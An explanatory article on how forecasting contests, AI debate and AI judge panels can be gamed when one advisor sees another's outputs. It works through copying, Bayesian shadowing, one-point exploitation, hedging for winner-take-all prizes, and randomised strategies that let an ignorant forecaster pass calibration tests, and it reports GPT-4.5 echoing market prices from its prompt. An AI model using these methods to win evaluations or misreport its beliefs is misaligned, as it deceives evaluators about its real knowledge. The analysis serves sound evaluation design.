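# Copying and shadowing between AI advisors: how to compare advisors that can see each other's outputs

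## What is compared, how it is scored, and who can see what

An advisor is an AI system or a person whose forecasts, answers or recommendations are compared with those of others. Comparisons between AI advisors have become common. Forecasting contests rank them on questions about elections, wars and prices. In AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Some developers also combine several AI judges into a panel that grades or monitors another model's work.

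*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot named laertes led the summer season of the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems forecast the same questions, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions.

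A ranking of advisors is supposed to measure what each one knows, but it can fail when one advisor sees another's answers. Advisor A is informed, meaning it knows the true probabilities, or at least more than its rival. Advisor B is uninformed but can see A's answers. B can repeat them (copying), base its own answers on a prediction of A's next one (shadowing), move its report away from its true belief to improve its chance of finishing ahead (hedging), or choose whatever answer beats A's under the rules (exploiting). How well B does depends on how answers are scored, what B can see, whether the truth is ever revealed, and what earns the prize.

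### Why both advisors get the same questions

Judging a forecaster in isolation is hard. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, explains that how impressive an 85% hit rate is depends entirely on how difficult the questions were, and that even 100% is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise tomorrow. Evaluators therefore compare forecasters with each other.

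Comparing scores works best when everybody answers the same questions, but they don't always. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published a July post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later figures of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, but adds that the people answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation that the institute acknowledges grows less reliable over time.

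Giving A and B the same questions in the same weeks removes this difficulty. It also makes copying possible, because if B can see A's answer to a question, it can submit that answer as its own.

A comparison can show which advisor is better without showing that the better one is right. In an example from *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but a sound comparison should still favour the one who says 60%, which is closer to the true probability of 50%.

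### Two scores that reward honesty

Suppose the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. The advisor reports a probability *y* of rain, and the outcome *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry.

The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, is 1 − (*y* − *x*)². A forecast of 70% earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it rains and 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if it doesn't. (Many publications drop the "1 −" and report the squared error, so lower is better. Here higher is always better.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened, which is ln *y* if it rains and ln(1 − *y*) if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero.

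Both are proper scoring rules. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the strict version of the definition: whatever probability the forecaster believes, reporting it earns a higher expected score than reporting any other. The table shows the scores A should expect from four possible reports if it believes the chance of rain is 70%. The last column uses 1 minus the plain distance between *y* and *x*, a scheme that looks just as sensible but isn't proper.

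| A's report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected score by plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% (A's belief) | **0.79** | **−0.611** | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | minus infinity | **0.70** |

The Brier and logarithmic scores reward A for reporting the probability it actually holds, whereas plain distance rewards it for claiming certainty even when it is unsure.

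The algebra shows why this holds for any belief *p*, not only 70%. The expected Brier score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)². The middle term is the uncertainty of the weather, which A cannot change. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *y* = *p*. The expected logarithmic score is *p* ln *y* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *y*). Its slope, *p*/*y* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *y*), is zero only at *y* = *p*, and the curve bends downwards on both sides, so the expected score is highest there.

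The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at extreme probabilities. An advisor that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses at most one point under the Brier score, but its loss under the logarithmic score is infinite, and its average stays infinite however well it does later.

Harford explains that on ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. One scale with those properties takes the square root of the Brier score (the average squared error), subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. On that scale, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

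A proper scoring rule gives an advisor a reason to report what it believes, but the score doesn't depend on where that belief came from. If B reads A's 70% and adopts it, B's honest report is now 70%, and B gets the same score as A.

### Calibration

An advisor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Suppose it rains on 100 of 200 days. Advisor A distinguishes between kinds of day. Advisor B, which has not yet seen A's outputs, knows only that it rains half the time, so it gives a 50% chance of rain every morning.

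| Advisor and forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| A says 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| A says 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B says 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Real records rarely match forecasts this exactly, since over 50 days forecast at 40%, luck alone commonly moves the count by three or four. The Brier score does distinguish them, averaging 0.795 for A and 0.75 for B, because A's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones and B's don't. So a good advisor should be calibrated, but calibration is weak evidence that an advisor knows anything. Kavaler and Smorodinsky trace its use as a test to the statistician Philip Dawid. They also report Foster and Vohra's result that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass the calibration test every time by choosing forecasts partly at random.

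If B sees A's forecast each morning before giving its own, it can copy that forecast. B's single row then becomes the same three rows as A's, and neither calibration nor the Brier score can distinguish the two advisors.

### What B can see

Visibility comes in three levels: nothing, past outputs only, and the current output too.

With no visibility, B answers without having seen anything from A. Witkowski and colleagues' model is of this type, since all forecasters report on all events at the same time, before any outcome is known. B may still guess what A will say, but only from general knowledge of how forecasters behave.

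Kavaler and Smorodinsky study the level at which forecasters see each other's past outputs. In each round, the two forecasters announce their probabilities simultaneously, before the outcome is known. Each may use the full history of earlier rounds, including the other's forecasts. B can therefore use the other forecaster's earlier probabilities, but not its current one.

At the level of the current output, B reads A's answer to a question before giving its own. Late entrants have this access in any contest that publishes answers as they arrive, as does the second speaker in a debate. The organiser can lower the level of access by sealing answers until all are in, if necessary with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Sealing hides answers only during the current round, because they become past outputs once the organiser opens them.

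A's old answers can be very useful to B. Many forecasting questions stay open for weeks, and an advisor that put a ceasefire at 30% on Monday will probably say something close to 30% on Tuesday, so the old answers include A's standing forecasts on questions that are still undecided. They also show A's habits, such as rarely going above 90% or moving slowly after news. Once outcomes are known, B can score A's forecasts to learn how skilled A is and judge how much weight to give its opinion on different subjects.

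On a wholly new question, B has no existing forecast to copy, so A's past outputs help only as far as they let B predict what A will report next. If A reports the true probability and B reports its best guess of A's number, B's expected Brier score is worse than A's by the square of B's error in guessing. An error of 5 percentage points produces a gap of 0.0025, which would take a very long contest to detect. An error of 30 points produces a gap of 0.09, more than the whole gap between the two advisors in the calibration example. A follower therefore does well on slow, familiar questions and badly on sudden ones, and it will be hard to tell from an expert in a contest made up mostly of slow questions.

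### Whether the truth ever appears

So far we have assumed that the outcome becomes known and can be used to score both advisors. This is true of rain forecasts, because whether it rains doesn't depend on which forecast anyone believed.

Recommendations often lack an observable outcome to score. Suppose A advises a company to repair a failing server and B advises replacing it. The company can do only one, so it never learns how the other would have turned out, and each advisor's record depends partly on how often people followed its advice. Conditional forecasts have the same problem. Alexander's example is a question about how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody observes the case the forecast was about.

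Sometimes the correct answer is never known, or is known too late to be useful. AI judges constantly have to decide things like which of two essays is better argued, and nobody can look up the answer. Distant forecasts can't be checked in time. The Astral Codex Ten post describes asking two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7% and Preseen's 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. These forecasts can't be scored until 2040, so for now their agreement is the only evidence available, and it would be much weaker evidence if one of the three had seen another's number first.

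Without an outcome, there is no *x* to put into either formula, so any reward has to depend on how the advisors' answers relate to one another, which a copier can manipulate.

### Paying for the score or paying for the win

An organiser can pay each advisor according to its own average score or give a prize to the advisor with the best one. Both reward good scores, but a proper scoring rule ensures that honest reporting is an advisor's best strategy only under the first scheme.

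Witkowski and colleagues show how a contest that pays only the winner can encourage exaggeration. In their example, two forecasters believe that the chance of an event is 80% and 90%, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, which is a reason to avoid it in a contest that pays by score, but not in one that pays only the winner. To use this strategy, the forecaster needs some idea of what its rival will report, so it matters whether it can see the rival's forecast.

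Andrew Landgraf did this in the 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, and won. Landgraf told Kaggle afterwards that the method was to model the games, model what the other competitors were likely to submit, and then search for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues observe that most real forecasting contests rank their entrants, and the rank matters even when little money depends on it. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster. Developers of AI forecasters can also win money, since Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers them a share of $175,000 in prizes a year.

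Scores are also close enough for small manoeuvres to matter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best of 274 bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. When advisors are that close, luck decides much of the ranking, and an entrant that cares only about its rank may gain more from positioning its forecasts relative to its rivals' than from learning a little more about the world.

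## Working out what an advisor gains by watching its rival

Suppose A reports the true probability on every question, and B knows only what it can learn from A. We can then calculate how much expected score B loses with each of its four moves. The loss is small whenever B can see a recent forecast.

### Copying with a delay

Delayed copying requires only A's past outputs. Every morning B submits A's forecast from the day before. If A's forecast has since changed by *d*, B's is *d* away from the true probability, so B's expected Brier score is *d*² below A's. Suppose the daily change in A's forecasts on standing questions has a standard deviation of 0.03. B then scores only 0.03², or 0.0009, below A per question on average. In the earlier rain example, A's knowledge of which days were likely to be wet was worth 0.045, fifty times as much.

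The penalty for copying an old forecast grows in proportion to the delay. If A could tell that its forecast would rise tomorrow, A would raise it today, so an advisor that always reports the true probability makes revisions that nobody can predict from earlier ones. The revisions are therefore uncorrelated and their expected squares add up, so the penalty for a ten-day-old copy is 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009.

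ForecastBench provides a check on this figure. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, where a crowd's trades or forecasts produce a running probability, and the benchmark gives contestants the probability from about ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares that older probability with the one on the day of the deadline across 3,175 resolved questions. The average squared error was 0.0843 for the older probability and 0.0767 for the fresh one. The ten-day delay therefore added 0.0076 to the error, which corresponds to a daily movement in the probability of just under 0.03.

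A delayed copier's average loss is also limited. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a forecast *p* as *p*(1 − *p*) and prove that a rational forecaster's squared revisions add up, on average, to the uncertainty they remove. In one of their examples, a person waits to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads. The forecast starts at 25%, and the squared revisions add up to 1/16 or 5/16 depending on the tosses, with an average of 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. On a question that starts at 50%, the expected total is at most 0.25, however dramatic the news. If the question stays open for 100 days and the organiser scores it daily, a day-old copy therefore loses at most 0.0025 a day on average.

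Real forecasters also revise more than they should. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. If some of A's daily movement is random noise, the size of A's revisions overstates how much B loses by missing them.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. A forecast that stays the same for 99 days and jumps by 30 points on the hundredth has the same mean squared movement, 0.0009, as one that moves by 3 points every day. In the first case, B matches A perfectly until there is news, then does badly for a day.

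Language models already copy forecasts they are shown. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. It was also the highest-ranked language model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer models.

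Dominus then calculated what pure copying would earn. A contestant that submitted the old price unchanged would score 70.93 on ForecastBench's index for market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored that or less. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the market's doesn't prove copying, since a contestant could have looked up a live price or reached the same number independently.

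### Shadowing with a weighted mixture

Plain copying is risky if B doesn't know whether A's forecasts are any good. B can protect itself by mixing A's forecasts with its own and weighting each by its past accuracy. This version of shadowing requires A's current output.

B starts with half its weight on A's forecast and half on a fallback forecast, such as 50% for everything. On each question, it reports the weighted average of the two. Once the outcome is known, B multiplies each weight by the probability that forecast gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This applies Bayes' rule to the question of which forecaster to believe.

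Suppose A reports an 80% chance of rain every day. B's first report is 65%. If it rains, B's weight on A rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and its second report is 68%. If it rains again, the weight rises to 0.72 and the third report is 72%.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. Let *a*₁, *a*₂, … be the probabilities A gave to the actual outcome of each question, and let *q*₁, *q*₂, … be those the fallback gave.

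- On the first question, B gave the outcome a probability of ½*a*₁ + ½*q*₁.
- B's weight on A is then ½*a*₁ / (½*a*₁ + ½*q*₁), so on the second question B gave the outcome a probability of (½*a*₁*a*₂ + ½*q*₁*q*₂) / (½*a*₁ + ½*q*₁).
- When we multiply these two probabilities, the denominator cancels and leaves ½*a*₁*a*₂ + ½*q*₁*q*₂.
- The same cancellation happens at every later question. After *T* questions, the product of B's probabilities is half the product of A's plus half the product of the fallback's.

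The fallback's part can't be negative, so B's product is at least half of A's. A total logarithmic score is the logarithm of this product, and halving a number lowers its logarithm by ln 2. **B's total logarithmic score therefore never falls more than ln 2, about 0.69, below A's, however long the test lasts.**

If A says 80% for 100 days and it rains on 80 of them, A's total is −50.0. An advisor that says 50% every day gets −69.3, and B gets −50.7, about ln 2 below A. Over 1,000 questions, a shortfall of ln 2 is less than 0.0007 per question. A likelihood-ratio test favours the advisor whose forecasts gave the full sequence of outcomes the higher probability. It could never favour A over B by more than 2 to 1.

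The derivation requires no assumptions about the weather or A's honesty. It also applies to the fallback, so B's total stays within ln 2 of what its own forecasts would have given, even if A forecasts badly. With *N* rivals and a starting weight of 1/*N* on each, B's total stays within ln *N* of the best rival's (only about 4.6 for 100 rivals), even though B doesn't know at the start which rival that will be.

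Researchers know this problem as prediction with expert advice. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes it as a game in which the experts reveal their predictions in each round before the player makes its own. The player tries to keep its regret small, where regret is its total loss minus the best expert's. For *N* experts, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives a general regret bound of (1/η) ln *N*, which holds for the many scoring rules that have a property called mixability. The constant η depends on the rule and is 1 for the logarithmic score.

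The Brier score has this property too. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (2007) gives a strategy whose total loss is never more than ln *N* above the best expert's, and proves that no strategy can guarantee a smaller gap. The strategy combines the forecasts using a formula more complicated than a weighted average. The paper's version of the score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the loss on a yes-or-no question, so the limit is half of ln *N* on the scale used here. For a single rival and a fallback, that is 0.35 points over the whole contest.

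In that literature, the player aims to follow the best expert closely, so low regret is a success. In a test of what advisors know, low regret means that B can nearly match the best contestant without knowing anything.

If the organiser hides A's current answer, the guarantee no longer covers A, and the gap between B and A keeps growing instead of staying within a fixed limit. B can still build a mixture, but only from forecasts it can compute, such as A's number from yesterday. This keeps B within ln 2 of an imaginary advisor that repeats A's forecasts one day late, but that advisor falls further behind A with every question. For forecasts near 70% that move by 0.03 a day, the expected loss from the delay is about 0.002 per question in logarithmic score, or about 2 over 1,000 questions. On new questions, B has no old forecast to use and must say 50%. If A correctly says 70%, B loses 0.08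 each time, so the gap passes 2 after about 25 questions. The gap therefore grows slowly if most of the questions are old.

B can try to improve on copying A's latest forecast by predicting A's next one from its earlier ones. This can work only if A makes predictable errors. If A updates correctly, its revisions are unpredictable, and yesterday's forecast is already the best guess at today's. Suppose news should move a forecast from 50% to 70%, but A always moves half the distance on the first day and the rest on the second. When B sees A go from 50% to 60%, it can go straight to 70%. B then matches A's second-day forecast without having read the news, while an advisor that just copied A's last forecast would still be at 60%.

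### Exploiting a forecast in plain view

If B can see A's current forecast, and the organiser counts who came closer on each question, B shouldn't copy it exactly. If A correctly gives an event a 70% chance and B says 71%, B comes closer whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

B loses almost no accuracy in gaining its advantage. Its Brier score is 0.0059 higher than A's when the event happens and 0.0141 lower when it doesn't, which makes it 0.0001 worse on average. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.0092 per question, so the average over *n* questions has a standard error of 0.0092/√*n*. An evaluator would therefore need about 34,000 questions to detect the gap of 0.0001 at two standard errors.

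In general, the number of separate questions needed is *n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the true probability and *d* is the distance between the two forecasts. The delayed copier is typically 3 points away from A, so detecting it at the same standard would take about 3,700 questions.

When B sees that A's forecast is below 50%, it forecasts one point lower. In the 200-day rain record from the calibration example, B would forecast 19%, 39% and 71% where A forecast 20%, 40% and 70%. B would be closer to the outcome on 140 of the 200 days, so it would beat A on 70% of days.

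Statisticians have studied this advantage since at least 1980, when Steele and Zidek's *Optimal Strategies for Second Guessers* worked out the best rules for a player who hears an opponent's guess at an unknown quantity before guessing. In a related game between equally good players, the second player moves its private guess right beside the first player's guess. *Success probabilities for second guessers* (online 2016) proves that the second player wins at least three-quarters of the time if the guesses scatter symmetrically around the truth.

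On a line, the two private guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time. The second player then wins by moving towards the first player's guess, which puts it on the correct side of that guess. The other half of the time, both guesses fall on the same side, and the second player wins if its own guess was nearer, which happens in half of those cases. The second player therefore wins ½ + ¼ = ¾ of the time. *Limit theorems for out guesses with mean-guided second guessing* (online 2016) treats long series of such contests, in which the second player only says "larger" or "smaller" each time, and describes the second player's advantage as "enormous".

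The trick still works with yesterday's forecast, but less well, because B doesn't know A's exact current forecast. If A said 70% yesterday and moves by 3 percentage points a day, B can say 73% today. B will then be above A about 84% of the time and closer to the outcome on about 62% of questions. The larger margin raises B's penalty to 0.0018 per question, which is still tiny.

Counting question-by-question wins is a poor rule, and most contests add up the scores instead. Even then, B gains a great deal from seeing A's forecasts. The table assumes that the true probability is 30% or 70% on every question and that B can't tell which without seeing A's forecast. The advisor with the higher total Brier score wins the prize, and a coin toss settles ties. A is honest throughout.

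| What B sees | What B reports | B's chance over 100 questions | B's chance over 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% every time | 1.7% | Less than one in a billion |
| A's forecast from yesterday | The same number | 37% | 15% |
| A's current forecast | One point closer to 0% or 100% | 46% | 37% |
| A's current forecast | The same number | 50% | 50% |

An advisor with no information of its own and no access to A's answers is easy to detect in a long contest. With a day-old copy of A's answers, the same advisor still has a 15% chance of winning after 1,000 questions.

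### Hedging when only the winner gets paid

An advisor can often hedge using only its rival's past outputs. Both the leader and the followers can hedge, but the leader moves in a different direction.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analyse contests decided only by who has the highest total Brier score. Each event in their main example is a toss of a biased coin. The less likely side has probability *p*. A knows which side that is, but B thinks both sides are equally likely. An upset is a toss that lands on the less likely side.

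With one event and two forecasters, neither reports its belief in equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone. A claims to be certain that there will be no upset. B picks one side at random and claims to be certain of that. Half the time B picks the same side as A, and they tie, which gives B half of those wins. The other half of the time B picks the opposite side and wins if there is an upset. B's chance of winning is therefore ¼ + *p*/2. **If *p* is 30%, the advisor that knows nothing wins 40% of the time.**

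Either advisor would lower its chance of winning by reporting honestly. If B reported 50%, it would beat A only after an upset, and its chance would fall to 30%. If A reported 30%, or anything else short of certainty, B's random pick would beat it half the time, and A's chance would fall from 60% to 50%. Against nine uninformed advisors that each pick a side at random, A wins only 14% of the time, and each of the nine wins nearly 10%.

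The equilibrium is already complicated with two events. Monroe and colleagues solve it for values of *p* between one-third and one-half. If *p* is 40%, A reports 50% on both events three-eighths of the time. Otherwise it reports 50% on one event and claims certainty on the other, so it never reports 40%. B reports 50% on both events three-quarters of the time, and otherwise moves each report 25 points up or down at random. B wins about 44% of these contests.

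Nobody has found the equilibrium for longer contests, even in this simple setting, but Monroe and colleagues prove that it is not honest reporting. Suppose all the rivals honestly report 50%. Each is then guaranteed an average score of 0.75, so A wins whenever its own average is higher. If A gives every upset a probability *r*, it wins when the share of upsets is below (*r* + 0.5)/2. For *p* = 30% and 100 events, the results against one rival are as follows.

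| A's report | A's expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | A wins if upsets are below | A's chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 4.0 points | 1.8 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 40% (halfway to the rival) | 3.0 points | 0.9 | 45 | 0.08% |
| 49% (almost the same as the rival) | 0.4 points | 0.1 | 49.5 | 0.002% |

Moving halfway reduces A's expected lead by a quarter but halves the luck in the result. Monroe and colleagues compare this with a sports team that plays cautiously to protect a late lead. In this table, moving almost all the way is even better, but A is then exploiting the rival's known report, which only works if the rival reports exactly 50%. The halfway report allows for rivals that report slightly more or less than 50%.

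The proof compares the halfway report with the honest one for every possible set of outcomes. If the share of upsets is below the halfway figure (40% here), the halfway report beats every rival. If the share is above it, the halfway report is closer to the outcomes than the honest one, so A does at least as well as it would have by being honest. Since A wins with the halfway report in some cases where it would not have won with the honest one, A is strictly better off giving the halfway report. Any set of strategies in which everybody is nearly honest therefore gives A a reason to deviate.

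Adding more events doesn't fix this, because the thresholds are shares of the total. With 1,000 events, A still needs upsets to stay below 40% if it is honest and below 45% if it hedges. But A has much less reason to hedge in a longer contest. Over 100 events, hedging improves its chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points, while over 1,000 events an honest A's chance of losing is below one in a billion. A still hedges in a long contest only because accuracy earns no reward, so it loses nothing by hedging. Even a small reward for the score itself should be enough to keep the leader honest in a long contest.

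The formal theorem also needs a long contest, because it covers rivals whose reports are only approximately honest. Its sufficient condition requires about 2,300 events if *p* is 10% and about 39,000 if *p* is 30%. The paper illustrates the theorem with a contest of 32 events, which is too few to meet that condition. The table doesn't depend on the theorem, because the rival in the table reports exactly 50%.

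Hedging by the leader harms the forecasts more than the ranking. A is more likely to win when it hedges, so the better advisor still comes first, but anyone who uses its published 40% as a probability is off by 10 points. Monroe and colleagues also distinguish collecting accurate forecasts from picking the best forecaster. They conjecture that choosing the forecaster with the highest score can still identify the best one when there are enough events.

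### Exaggerating to catch up

An advisor that expects to lose wants the result to depend more on luck. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters of a single event who care about both their own score and beating the other. As Witkowski and colleagues describe the model, each forecaster receives a proper score plus a bonus for being the best, weighted by a parameter. A forecaster who wants to beat the other typically reports a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a recipient of these reports can correct for the exaggeration if they know how competitive the forecasters are.

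Crowded contests encourage exaggeration even when all the contestants have the same information. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough such contestants, every report in equilibrium is 0% or 100%, because someone will have claimed certainty in the right outcome and a moderate report can't beat that. If everybody knows that the chance of rain is 70%, four contestants are enough. In a large crowd, about 70% of contestants will claim that rain is certain and the rest that it is impossible. Individual forecasts are then useless, but their average is still close to 70%.

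The theorem requires the number of contestants to exceed 1 divided by the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes, so the number needed rises steeply with the number of questions. Ten independent events with a 70% chance each would require about 170,000 contestants. The theorem therefore describes a crowd betting on a handful of events better than it describes a few AI systems answering hundreds of questions.

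In a long contest between two advisors, blind exaggeration often fails. In the 100-event example, if B reports 40% or 60% at random instead of 50%, its chance of beating an honest A falls from 1.7% to roughly 1%, because the loss in expected score outweighs the benefit of the added randomness. Against an A that has hedged to 40%, B's chance rises, but only from 0.08% to roughly 0.2%. In the published version of their paper, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) report finding no exaggerating strategy that worked for the uninformed advisor in numerical experiments with many events, and they conjecture that none exists in the limit.

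*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares winner-take-all contests, which push forecasts too far apart, with a market in which forecasters want to look well informed. If the market takes their forecasts as honest, these forecasters shade them towards what everybody already expected. An advisor may therefore exaggerate when competing on a leaderboard and stay close to expectations when advising a client.

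### When two contestants stay nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also identify contests in which rewarding only the winner does little harm. One question can change the difference between two total scores by at most one point. If the contest is close and the final difference is uncertain by many points, an advisor's chance of winning rises roughly in proportion to the points it gains on a question. Trying to win is then nearly the same as trying to score well, and under a proper scoring rule an advisor gets its best expected score by being honest.

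Their theorem covers two contestants and requires the following:

- Each contestant's uncertainty about the final difference has a standard deviation of at least 4 points, whatever it decides to report.
- Each contestant thinks that honest reporting gives it a reasonable chance and that no report would make it a strong favourite. In practice, its chance of winning must stay roughly between 20% and 80%.
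- The difference in scores on each question varies enough, and varies smoothly, so that no single value is especially likely.

When these conditions hold, every report is close to the contestant's true belief. At best, the permitted distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many questions.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the true probability is 30% and two equally good advisors say 20% and 40%. They need at least 480 questions before the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 4 points. But if one advisor is even slightly better, its lead grows faster than the random variation in the scores, and in a long contest the second condition fails. Monroe and colleagues expect the result to be most useful in contests of moderate length, and to weaken with three or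 more good contestants, because each then has to beat the best of the others and again has a reason to exaggerate.

Organisers can reduce these incentives by using a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning, or by showing contestants less. Monroe and colleagues suggest limiting what a leaderboard reveals, since contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most to gain from misreporting. Showing contestants each other's current forecasts is worse than showing a leaderboard, because it breaks the theorem's first condition. If B can see A's answers, it can copy all of them, and the final difference is then certain to be zero.

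## Ranking two advisors by the probability they gave to what happened

If an evaluator suspects B of following A, comparing B with an informed rival works much better than judging B alone from its own forecasts and the outcomes, although a copier can still force a tie. Judging B alone fails because an advisor that knows nothing can pass the usual tests, even if it has never seen a rival's forecast.

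### Why testing one advisor alone fails

Economists have studied such tests since the 1990s. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) calls this literature "strategic hypothesis testing". A test takes an advisor's forecasts and the outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. It is fair if it nearly always passes an advisor that reports the true probabilities. The calibration test is fair, but the randomising forecaster of Foster and Vohra's 1998 result can still pass it.

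B needs the randomness because any fixed rule would fail under some pattern of weather. If it rained whenever B's forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, B's low forecasts would always precede rain. Randomness prevents this because the weather can't depend on a random choice that B hasn't made yet.

In a simple version of the strategy, B uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it rained after each. Every morning it follows two rules:

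- If there is a forecast that B has never used, or one whose share of rainy days is within 5 points of what it should be, B uses that forecast.
- Otherwise, B finds two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors. For example, it may have rained on more than 45% of the days when B said 40%, but on fewer than 45% of the days when B said 50%. B picks one of the two at random.

Such a pair always exists. It can't rain less than 0% of the time after forecasts of 0%, or more than 100% of the time after forecasts of 100%, so the errors must switch from too much rain to too little somewhere in between. If it rains, the 40% forecast's record gets worse if B picked 40%, and the 50% forecast's record gets better if B picked 50%. A dry day has the opposite effects. B sets the odds of its random pick so that the expected worsening and improvement cancel whether or not it rains. The accumulated errors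 then grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of days, so they become negligible relative to the number of days. B ends up calibrated to within about 5 percentage points, and a finer set of forecasts would bring it closer.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) shows that an ignorant advisor can pass every fair test that uses only each day's forecast and the outcomes so far, so replacing calibration with a cleverer test of this kind doesn't help. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) outlines the reasoning behind such results by treating the test as a game between Nature, which chooses the probabilities, and B, which tries to pass.

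Suppose Nature tosses a coin every morning and sets the chance of rain at 80% for heads and 20% for tails. If nobody sees the coin, the chance of rain is 50%, and B is right to report 50%. This holds for any random choice Nature makes, because a lottery over probabilities is also a set of probabilities. If B knew the lottery, it could report those probabilities and would have to pass a fair test. B therefore has a good reply to everything Nature can do. A minimax theorem, a standard tool for games between opponents, then reverses the order of play, so B has a single random strategy that does almost as well without knowing what Nature chose.

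If a fair test passes a truthful advisor 95% of the time, B can choose any number of questions, say 10,000, and have at least a 94.9% chance of not being rejected within that many. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant advisor can't pass forever. But such tests require the forecasts an advisor would have made after events that haven't happened, which ordinary forecasting contests don't collect. Even under these tests, B can delay its rejection for as long as it likes.

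### What an informed rival changes

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test can identify which of two advisors is informed, without the evaluator knowing anything about the true probabilities. As before, *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the probabilities that A gave to the actual outcomes, and *b*₁, *b*₂, … are B's. After *T* questions, the likelihood ratio is

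(*a*₁/*b*₁) × (*a*₂/*b*₂) × … × (*a*_T/*b*_T).

The test favours A if the ratio is above 1 and B if it is below 1. The logarithm of the ratio is A's total logarithmic score minus B's, so an evaluator who already keeps those scores can run the test by subtraction.

In the coin example, B's 50% was beyond criticism when nobody saw the coin. Now suppose A sees it, and says 80% after heads and 20% after tails. It rains on about 80% of the days when A says 80%, but B still says 50% on all of them, so B's forecast is now open to criticism. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that Nature's lottery no longer reduces to a single set of probabilities, because one advisor knows which probabilities Nature drew.

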